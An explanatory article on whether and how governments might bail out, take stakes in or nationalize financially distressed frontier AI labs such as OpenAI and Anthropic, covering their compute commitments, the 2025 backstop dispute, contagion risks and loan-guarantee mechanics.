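# Government bailouts, equity stakes and nationalization of failing frontier AI labs

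## What a state rescue is and how an AI lab could come to need one

A state rescue is the use of public money, public credit or legal power to keep a company going when private investors and lenders will no longer do so. Governments have rescued banks, carmakers and aircraft-engine makers. Since late 2025, politicians and executives in the United States have argued over whether a frontier lab could be rescued too. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

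No government had rescued a frontier lab by early December 2026. The leading labs were growing fast, and Anthropic had just completed the largest stock market listing on record. Distress is hypothetical for now, but the labs have promised to buy computing power years ahead, in amounts that their present revenue could not cover.

### The forms of rescue

A bailout is public money or credit that a government gives to a firm that would otherwise fail to pay its debts. A backstop is a promise, explicit or only expected, that the government will cover losses if a borrower cannot. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, set off a public dispute in November 2025 by using the word. Government help can take several legal forms, which differ in how much public money they commit and how much control they give the government.

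| Form | How it works | Public money committed | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | The government promises a lender to repay the loan if the borrower defaults | None at first; up to the whole guaranteed sum after a default | Only the conditions in the contract |
| Direct loan | The government lends the money itself | The whole loan at once, which comes back with interest if the firm recovers | Only the conditions in the contract |
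| Passive stake | The government owns shares but has no board seat and no independent say in how the company runs | The price of the shares, or nothing extra if the company hands them over in return for other aid | Almost none |
| Voting stake | The government owns shares and votes them | The price of the shares | Grows with the fraction of votes; a majority can usually choose the board |
| Golden share | One special share lets the government veto named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns | Little or nothing | A veto over those decisions, with no power to start anything |
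| Conservatorship | A public body takes legal control of a troubled company and runs it without owning all of it | Open-ended: whatever the company needs to keep operating | Nearly complete, while it lasts |
| Full ownership | The state buys or takes all the shares | The purchase price or compensation, plus any later losses it covers | Complete |

A rescue that puts more public money at risk does not necessarily give the government more control. A guarantee on $100 billion of debt exposes taxpayers to a loss of up to $100 billion but gives the government no vote. A golden share costs almost nothing, yet the government could use it to block the sale of a lab's model weights. These are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

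Even a voting stake may give a government less control than it expects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a share structure in which a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. A trust of outside trustees, which also has no claim on profits, elects a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares with full economic rights but no votes. A government that bought every ordinary share of Anthropic would still have fewer votes than the founders, unless the rescue terms changed the company's charter.

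Governments often ask for warrants alongside a loan. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so the public gains if the firm recovers. Nationalization transfers a company, or control of it, from private owners to the state (the bottom two rows of the table). Soft nationalization is a gradual rise in state control over a company that stays privately owned, and it can happen to a healthy firm. The US government already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026, including the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Lichtenberg calls a public stake in labs that burn tens of billions a year "a bailout in a blazer", but the description fits only if the government pays the lab for the stake. A tax that labs pay in shares, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June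 2026, would give the public stock without providing the lab any cash.

### Short of cash, or worth less than the debts

An illiquid firm lacks the cash to pay bills now due, while an insolvent firm owes more than its assets are worth. A landlord with ten paid-off houses and an empty bank account is illiquid, and most lenders would gladly make that landlord a loan. If the houses instead carried mortgages larger than their value, the landlord would be insolvent, and a new loan would mostly pay off the old lenders and leave the new lender with the loss. Public loans work the same way, so officials want to know whether a firm is illiquid or insolvent before they lend to it.

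This is unusually hard to tell with a lab, because most of its value lies in profits it has yet to earn and many of its obligations do not appear on its balance sheet. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) describes documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. In them, the company estimated that at the end of 2025 it had $665 billion in purchase commitments to cloud providers through 2030, most of them off its balance sheet. Whether those commitments are a burden or a bargain depends on how much customers will pay for AI in 2029, which cannot be determined from any company's accounts.

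### Fixed bills and uncertain income

A lab has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. According to EconoTimes's *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a lab loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may not earn enough to cover the bill if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

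Anthropic has grown quickly while taking on commitments far larger than its revenue. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its purchase and lease commitments were about $895 billion, or $900.9 billion in its amended filing of November 10. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the latter total is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion, including that first year's payments, is due before the end of 2030. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, less than the first year's payments. Payments would then average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes,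 2026) also reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments that the stated total excludes.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay much of its cloud bill even if its AI is little used, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At least $475 billion of Anthropic's commitments are cloud purchases. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, or about $1 for every $44 of those purchases.

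AI labs can cancel some of their computing contracts at short notice. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. But Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing bought under short-term deals, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It is now replacing short-term deals with multi-year ones, which improves its margins today but makes its future spending harder to cut.

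None of this puts Anthropic near distress. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. The November listing then raised $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself, against debts of $6.2 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Ortutay also warned that Anthropic would probably run through its cash quickly without new funds. That seems unlikely in the next 12 months, because the company has enough money on hand to pay its computing bill for that period three times over. It is more plausible after 2027, if growth disappoints.

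OpenAI relies more on new money. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026), and the company expects $35 billion in 2026 and about $105 billion in 2027. It also expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to reporting by The Information relayed in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). In June, OpenAI was forecasting a cash burn of $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, as 龙 reported. The 2026 forecast has since risen by about 80%, but the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so most of the 2026 increase looks like spending brought forward from 2027.

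OpenAI has given different figures for its computing plans. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030, and a July presentation had $856 billion for the period to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so part of the rise may come from a broader definition. The same presentation projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, assuming things go well and revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030.

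Investors have lately been harder to persuade. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had raised $11 billion by early November, as Ehsan reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It was still trying to close the round in December. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

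OpenAI held a little over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and expected to burn about $41 billion over the rest of 2026. With the $11 billion added, that would leave roughly $43 billion at the end of the year, and the burn forecast for 2027 would use up nearly all of it. This rough estimate leaves out credit lines, new debt and any other money raised since March, so the true position is probably better. Still, OpenAI is counting on investors or lenders to keep supplying money.

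Revenue and funding also tend to fail together. In October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). News of such a shortfall lowers both the income a lab can expect and the price at which it can sell shares.

### A lab that grows 50% a year and runs out of cash

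A hypothetical lab has $80 billion in the bank. It has signed computing contracts that cost $50 billion in the first year and $90 billion, $130 billion and $170 billion in the next three. It spends another $10 billion a year on staff and everything else. It planned for revenue to double every year from $40 billion, but revenue grows by only 50% a year. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, assuming the lab raises no new money.

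| Year | Total costs | Planned revenue | Planned cash at year end | Actual revenue | Actual cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 140 | 160 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| 4 | 180 | 320 | 200 | 135 | −75 |

The lab enters year 3 with $20 billion in cash and loses $50 billion over the year, so it runs out after about five months. By then, its revenue is running at more than twice its year 1 level.

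Suppose the lab's computing bill levels off after year 4. Whether the lab is illiquid or insolvent then depends on how fast its revenue grows. If revenue keeps growing at 50%, it passes costs in year 5, and a rescuer who put in $75 billion could recover that sum, before interest, by the end of year 6. If growth drops to 20% after year 3, the lab needs about $177 billion and makes no surplus until year 7. If growth stops, the lab can never repay a loan. The accounts look the same in every case on the day the cash runs out, so a government deciding whether to lend would be betting on a growth rate, and its best information would probably be the lab's own forecasts.

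The terms of the lab's computing contracts matter as much as its growth. If the lab could cancel a third of its computing from the start of year 3 without losing customers, its cash would never fall below $13 billion. That assumption is generous, because less computing probably means fewer sales, but it shows why a supplier might accept a smaller bill before anyone asked the government for help. A lab could also sell shares at a low price or sell itself to a richer company.

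### Labs with rich parents, and the other firms a rescue would save

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta runs its own AI research. Both parent companies have large advertising businesses that can cover a lab's losses for years, so a funding shortfall would be an internal budget dispute. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google still planned to raise $80 billion in outside money for its AI buildout. It could raise that money because the company is profitable. If one of these labs got into trouble, its owner would probably make cuts or close it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to cover their losses. xAI is somewhere in between. Its owner, SpaceX, raised about $75 billion in its own listing in June, but SpaceX's AI division has lost more than it has made, as Ortutay notes.

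The rich companies are still exposed to the independent labs. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI arm, according to Kahn. Partners also finance much of OpenAI's construction, which Stan says is how its planned spending could rise while its projected cash burn fell. The partners' lenders, in turn, expect to be repaid from data center rent. When people talk of rescuing an AI lab, they may mean rescuing the lab itself, its partners or their lenders.

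Paying the lab's bills also protects its suppliers and their lenders from losses, and it is the surest way to keep the research staff and the models together. It also helps the lab's shareholders more than any other form of rescue. A government worried mainly about the credit markets could instead guarantee or buy the data-center loans and let the lab enter Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law under which a company keeps operating while it reorganizes its debts or sells its assets. Or it could rent the data centers itself or find another tenant, which would keep the machines running while a bankruptcy court decided who got the model weights.

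## Is any AI lab too important to fail? The 2025 dispute over a federal backstop

A firm is too big to fail when its collapse would hurt so many others that a government would rather pay to prevent it. People mostly used the phrase about banks until November 2025, when a conference interview started a public argument over whether it also applied to OpenAI.

### The backstop dispute

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal technology conference that a government guarantee could help labs pay for chips and data centers. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she said a backstop could "really drop the cost of the financing" and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of a project that its owners can fund with debt. She answered "Exactly" when the Journal's interviewer asked whether she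 meant a federal backstop.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. Without a federal guarantee, lenders might put up $7 billion at 9% interest, and the owners would supply the other $3 billion. With a guarantee, lenders might put up $9 billion at 5%, and the owners would supply only $1 billion. Annual interest would fall from $630 million to $450 million, despite the larger debt. If the project then failed and the building sold for $5 billion, the owners would lose $1 billion and taxpayers would lose $4 billion. Without the guarantee, the owners would lose $3 billion and the lenders $2 billion.

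Friar retracted the remark that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He said the United States had at least five major companies making frontier models and that "If one fails, others will take its place." Sam Altman posted the same day, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. On November 7, unnamed officials said a backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

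Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House science office for loan guarantees and other aid. In a November 18 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Warren told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have to rescue it. She objected to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and investors kept the gains, but not to loan guarantees or tax credits as such.

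Warren asked what help the administration planned to give AI companies, and whether it would extend a semiconductor tax credit or the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for building up defense industries, to cover them. She also asked for the dates and participants of any White House meetings about a backstop. Finally, she asked whether officials had prepared an explicit or implicit backstop, when they would use it and how taxpayers would share the benefits. She set a deadline of December 1. No reply appears to be public. In January 2026, Warren and three other senators described OpenAI's requests again in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), but they mentioned no answer to her questions.

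No official seems to have withdrawn the refusal by early December 2026, so it is probably still the government's position. But the administration has moved closer to the industry. Lichtenberg reported that by June, Trump was open to partial public ownership of AI labs. In October, Basu (2026) argued in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that Trump and the AI companies had tied their fortunes so closely that neither could disown a failure.

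### Could other labs take over?

Sacks's argument works well for a lab that fails through its own mistakes. Competitors could take on its customers, hire its staff and rent its data centers. OpenAI nearly lost its staff this way in 2023, when its board fired Altman and almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft. Albergotti (2025) cites the episode in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* to argue that a technology company is really a group of talented people, and that its failure usefully sends them to other companies. But Microsoft was rich and eager to hire. Staff leaving a lab in an industry-wide slump might find no such employer.

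Having five labs protects the country only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose half of each lab's risk comes from a single event that would cause all five to fail, such as investors deciding that AI will never be profitable. The chance of losing all five is then at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high, even though each lab's risk is still 10%.

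The labs do share a good deal of risk, because they sell similar products and depend on the same investors' view of AI. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay on OpenAI's political strategy, Leicht accepts that needing AI does not mean needing OpenAI, but he doubts that the distinction would hold in practice, since OpenAI's collapse would damage its many business partners and confidence in AI generally.

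Still, the example overstates the danger. A funding shortage would threaten OpenAI and Anthropic first, because Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers have rich parent companies. Those parents would probably cut back too. In *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) expects large technology companies to halt data center construction, fire workers and pause research in a bust. The United States would then have perhaps two frontier developers, working more slowly. Sacks would still be partly right that others would take a failed lab's place, but he could no longer promise the competition he was counting on.

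### How losses would spread

AI labs owe relatively little directly to lenders. Anthropic's debts, for example, are tiny compared with its computing commitments. The companies that build and run data centers do most of the borrowing, so the damage would begin when a lab stopped paying for computing.

The senators' January letter to Bessent describes how losses in AI could spread to the rest of the economy. Technology companies expected to spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028, about $1.4 trillion of it from their own cash. Private credit funds would supply around $800 billion of the rest. These funds lend directly to companies, and because the loans rarely trade, their true value is hard to know. If AI revenue disappointed, the senators expected trouble first at "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing and have no other business. Their lenders would take losses, and investors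 would mark down other AI debt. Anyone who had lent short-term money to a fund full of such debt might then rush to withdraw it, forcing the fund to sell assets at low prices. Lenders who had lost money this way would cut credit to businesses with no connection to AI.

One of these neoclouds, CoreWeave, had borrowed more than $14 billion by late 2025. OpenAI had agreed to pay it $22 billion for computing. The chipmaker Nvidia owned a significant stake in CoreWeave, supplied its chips and had promised to pay through 2032 for cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose money on its shares, lose future chip sales and have to pay for unsold capacity, all at once.

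Taxpayers could bear some of the losses even if no one decides on a rescue. Private equity firms have bought life insurers with at least $1.5 trillion in assets and moved much of the money into private credit, according to Dayen (2026), the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. In 2024 these insurers put 49.5% of their new investment into privately placed assets, against about 14% for independent life insurers. Dayen draws on a law paper, and *Private Credit's State Backstop* (Granato and Drall, 2026) explains that failed life insurers do not go through bankruptcy. Instead, state guaranty funds pay their policyholders, up to a cap that is around $300,000 in some states, and charge the surviving insurers. In 44 states those insurers can then subtract the whole payment from their state taxes over several years.

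If a failed insurer left a $10 billion hole in its covered policies, the other insurers would first pay the $10 billion themselves. They would later recover nearly all of it from state budgets and lose only the interest. Lawmakers had to vote to rescue financial firms in 2008, but Granato points out in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026) that an insurance bailout of this kind would happen automatically and that hardly anyone might notice. Such a bailout would also be hard to run. The system wasn't tested when AIG, the largest insurer to collapse in 2008, got into trouble, because the Federal Reserve and Congress rescued the company first.

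The chance that an AI bust would start this chain is much less clear. Granato and Drall estimate that private credit default rates above 15% could make insurers insolvent. If data center loans made up a fifth of an insurer's private loans and every other borrower kept paying, three-quarters of the data center loans would have to default to reach 15%. But other borrowers might default too, because a crash big enough to ruin data centers would probably bring a recession. Private credit is also exposed to AI doing well, because its funds lent heavily to software companies. Dayen reports that some of these companies have buckled as AI took over their products' tasks.

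Officials were fairly calm about private credit in the first half of 2026. In February, Bessent played down worries about it and said large companies such as Microsoft could afford their AI spending, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bessent defends corporate spending on AI and dismisses concerns about private credit* (2026). In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed private credit among the vulnerabilities that were growing but might be less urgent. In May, the Federal Reserve reported that withdrawals from certain private credit funds posed limited risk, although the largest life insurers had borrowed heavily by past standards, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). Truth on the Market's *Private Credit, Public Panic* (2026) calls private credit a plausible but unproven source of risk to life insurers and says regulators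 already collect the data needed to settle the question.

By November, the Bank of England was warning that the scale and breadth of AI financing were making the global financial system more vulnerable. It expected the biggest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) adds that the Bank thought stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another because the financing had become complex, circular and opaque.

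Losses can also spread through the stock market, where the sums are larger. Ramzanali cites an estimate that an AI crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. But falling share prices have not usually been enough to prompt a rescue. After March 2000, the Nasdaq index lost about 80% of its value and thousands of internet companies disappeared, but the federal government did not rescue them. It intervened in 2008 because the losses had reached lenders that the rest of the economy relied on. A smaller test came in July 2026, when the Nasdaq had its second fall of at least 10% that year and Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI, lost 67% of its portfolio's value. No frontier lab needed public money afterwards.

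### China, and customers who cannot easily switch

Friar called AI "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China in the same interview. Shakeel Hashim, a technology journalist quoted by Albergotti, thinks the idea of a backstop follows from such talk. He argues that if the United States must win an AI race to survive, public money is the "natural endpoint", because no government would lose that race to avoid the cost of a loan. This argument is hard to resist if one accepts its premise.

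A lab's bankruptcy would help China only if the United States lost what made the lab valuable. If American companies hired the researchers and bought the model weights and chips, most of that value would stay in the country. The danger is greater if every American buyer is short of money at the same time, or if the research team breaks up for good. Leicht adds that voters would ask why a technology important enough to rescue had missed its revenue forecasts, so the crash itself would weaken the strategic case for a rescue. The US government saved the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it, and the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 largely because they employed so many people in Michigan, a swing state. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, which is not a swing state.

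Public agencies and hospitals may also come to depend on a particular lab's models. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* points out that the Trump administration has been speeding up the government's adoption of AI. Many of these customers could sign up with another lab within days, but a hospital that had built a model into its medical records would need longer to check that the replacement made no new and dangerous mistakes. That is a good reason to keep the old service running for some months. A bankruptcy court could arrange this, or a short government contract could pay for it, so the customers' dependence is a weak reason to save the company's shareholders.

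### The case for letting a lab fail

Leicht argues that an AI crash would destroy less that is useful than the collapse of the carmakers would have. Much of the planned spending is on unbuilt data centers and chips that have not yet shipped. Existing data centers could serve other customers at a lower price, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert. His argument is convincing for buildings and power connections but less so for chips, which lose value quickly as better ones appear. He also admits that investors would recover far less than they paid.

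Other opponents of a rescue worry more about who would benefit. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, remind Democrats that the Obama administration suffered for years from the belief that it had saved the bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. They want the party to refuse any rescue of AI companies and think voters would reward it. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the bailout demands that would follow a crash. In November 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* asked Democrats to rule out public funds under any circumstances.

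Ruling out a bailout under "any circumstances" goes too far. If a lab's collapse were about to bring down several large insurers, a government that refused to act would hurt millions of policyholders who had no part in the lending. Ramzanali is more flexible. He wants Congress to refuse to bail out AI firms and their financiers and to spend on unemployment insurance and public research, but he says any financial relief should give the public something in return, such as shares.

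Refusing a bailout has plenty of political support. Quartz noted that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Trump White House both opposed one in 2025, and in a poll that Basu cites, 74% of Americans said they do not trust AI executives. But the government went ahead with the 2008 bank rescue even though it was also deeply unpopular.

### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

A government has good reason to say in advance that it will never rescue a lab, because lenders will be more careful if they believe it. But once a crisis comes, lenders have already made their loans, and the promise can no longer affect those decisions. Suppose a lab's collapse would cost the economy $200 billion and a rescue would cost $60 billion. A government that cares about the immediate damage will pay the $60 billion, whatever it said before. Economists call this problem time inconsistency,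 meaning that the best policy to announce is not the best one to carry out later.

Lenders can make the same calculation. If they expect the government to rescue a lab, they lend it more and charge less interest. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. The lab then grows, so its collapse would do more harm and a rescue becomes even harder to refuse. "How financial distress and rescue affect spending on safety" discusses whether moral hazard would also make a lab less careful about safety.

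Sacks ran into this problem within three weeks. In late November 2025 he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and wrote, "We can't afford to go backwards." Some people took this as support for a bailout. Jain reports in *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* that he replied that he had already opposed one and did not think one was needed. His positions are consistent unless a crisis comes, and a lender would want to know which he would give up in that case.

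Leicht thinks OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it could from an actual bailout, which he doubts would restore investors' trust. The impression makes it harder for politicians to withdraw their support for AI, and it reassures partners who are nervous about signing long contracts. Friar undermined it by speaking openly about a backstop. Officials who might have stayed vague had to reject the idea, and critics began to treat even OpenAI's ordinary policy requests as attempts to get a bailout. Leicht therefore doubts that she was testing public opinion on purpose.

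Lenders did not behave as if Washington would cover everyone's losses. In November 2025, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $640,000 a year, up from roughly $360,000 in September. Insuring the same amount of Microsoft's debt cost about $34,000 a year in early December. CoreWeave is a neocloud, and a rescue might save a lab but let its suppliers fail, so these prices do not show what lenders expected for OpenAI itself. OpenAI's valuation has also more than doubled since then, and its failure would now hurt more people.

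Some government decisions since then may have made it harder to keep refusing a rescue. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. It classifies several recent measures as covert bailouts, including a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The word "bailout" doesn't fit most of these measures well, since they would help healthy companies as much as failing ones. A more relevant decision came in the summer of 2026, when the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted some data center debt from important rules. The exemption makes the debt easier to package and sell throughout the financial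 system, and if more investors hold it, a future government would hurt more people by refusing a rescue.

A government's promise not to rescue AI labs is easier to believe if keeping it would do less damage. Granato and Drall would charge life insurers and their parent companies before a failure, as federal deposit insurance charges banks, so that the money would already be there and would come from the firms taking the risk. A government could also decide in advance who would run a failed lab's models for the customers that need them, and on what terms other companies could take over its data centers. Pledges like the one the Revolving Door Project wants would make a rescue more embarrassing for politicians without reducing the damage from a collapse.

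## Loan guarantees and emergency loans

A loan guarantee is probably the easiest rescue for a government to agree to, because the government pays nothing when it signs. It may have to pay years later if the borrower defaults, and US budget law has rules for estimating that cost in advance. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can also lend in an emergency without asking Congress for money. It did so for the insurer AIG in 2008, but Congress has since barred it from lending just to save a particular company.

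### How a guarantee works

The borrower first applies to a government agency, which estimates the chance of default and signs a promise to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. The agency usually charges a fee for this. A bank or a group of bond investors then supplies the money, and the borrower pays them interest. If the borrower defaults, the lender claims its money from the agency. The agency takes over the lender's rights, sells whatever the borrower pledged as security and bears the rest of the loss.

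Lenders charge less for guaranteed loans and cover a larger share of a project's cost, as in the earlier data center example, because they rely on the government to repay them if the borrower defaults. With a full guarantee, a bank financing chips has little need to consider their resale value.

Suppose a lab can borrow $100 billion at 9% interest, or at 5% with a government guarantee. The guarantee saves the lab $4 billion a year. Suppose also that the lab has a 25% chance of defaulting and that the government would recover 40% of the money after a default. The government then has a 25% chance of losing $60 billion and a 75% chance of losing nothing, which gives an expected loss of $15 billion before fees.

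Lenders were charging the lab an extra $4 billion a year because they might lose their money. The guarantee moves that risk to taxpayers, so most of the lab's saving is not a gain to the country. The smaller interest bill does make default a little less likely, but $4 billion a year would not rescue a lab that was $50 billion short.

An agency can limit moral hazard by guaranteeing only part of a loan. If it covered 80% of the loan above and shared any recoveries proportionally with the lenders, its expected loss would fall to $12 billion, and the lenders would bear the other $3 billion. They would charge more than 5% interest, but they would also have a reason to check the lab's forecasts.

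### How the budget records the cost

Before 1990 the federal budget counted only cash going in and out. This made guarantees politically attractive, according to *Federal Assistance to Troubled Industries* (Webel, Labonte and colleagues, 2020), because they appeared to cost nothing unless the borrower defaulted. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to estimate the lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee and record it in the year when the borrower gets the money (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Credit Programs*).

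Officials calculate this figure, known as the subsidy cost, by adding up the payments they expect to make to lenders and subtracting the fees and recoveries they expect to collect. They convert future sums into today's money using the interest rate on Treasury bonds. Except in entitlement programs and a few others, Congress must then appropriate the subsidy cost, so a guarantee competes with ordinary spending for money.

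In the example above, suppose any default would come in year five, Treasury bonds yield 4% and the lab pays a 2% fee at the start. The expected loss of $15 billion is worth $12.3 billion today, and the fee brings in $2 billion. Congress would therefore have to appropriate the remaining $10.3 billion, the subsidy cost, to support $100 billion of borrowing.

If officials put the chance of default at 10% instead of 25%, the subsidy cost would fall to $2.9 billion. If that estimate proved too optimistic, the Treasury would cover the difference without another vote, because the 1990 act provides permanent funding for such corrections. An administration that wanted to help a lab would therefore have an incentive to accept the lab's own revenue forecasts.

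The official method also leaves out market risk, the risk that losses come when the whole economy is doing badly. Private investors charge extra for this risk. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* compares the official figures with "fair-value" estimates that include it. All the loans and guarantees expected in 2027 would save the government $15.3 billion by the official method but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. The cost of the $226 billion of commercial lending among them rises from $0.2 billion to $19.0 billion.

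One way to estimate fair value is to multiply the expected loss by a factor based on what private investors charge for risk. With a factor of two, the guarantee in the example would cost $22.7 billion. Fair value is probably the better guide for AI, since a lab would be most likely to fail in a slump that also hurt its competitors, suppliers and the stock market. A $100 billion guarantee would be large by federal standards, equal to 44% of all the commercial lending that the Congressional Budget Office expects in 2027.

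### What OpenAI asked for, and for whom

OpenAI's letter of October 27, 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was mostly about electricity and factories. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024. He asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers, including producers of copper, electrical steel, rare earths and semiconductor materials, and makers of transformers and other grid equipment. He also wanted a national reserve of raw materials and federal loans for transmission lines, but none of the loans or guarantees he proposed would go to OpenAI.

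Companies that build chip factories in the United States can claim a tax credit, worth 35% according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Lehane also wanted Congress to extend it to chip suppliers, grid components, AI servers and AI data centers. If every dollar qualified, a 35% credit on $100 billion of data centers would cost the Treasury $35 billion. That is more than twice the expected loss on the guarantee in the example, and the Treasury would pay it even if AI did well. The credit would go to the data centers' owners, many of which are OpenAI's partners. It would do little for a lab that had already run out of cash, because someone has to pay for a data center before claiming a credit on it.

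After Sarah Friar's remarks about a backstop, Sam Altman distinguished guarantees for chip plants from guarantees for data centers. Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI had talked to the government about guarantees to build chip factories in the United States but had not formally applied for any. PYMNTS quoted Altman as calling help for the domestic supply chain "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". Critics such as the AI commentator Gary Marcus thought the October letter contradicted him. Altman replied that the proposals were for the whole sector, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025).

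Altman's distinction fits Lehane's letter fairly well. In her own November letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee website, Elizabeth Warren said the Defense Production Act money Lehane requested could prop up OpenAI's investments in commercial data centers. That overstates the request, because Lehane asked for the money to go to manufacturers.

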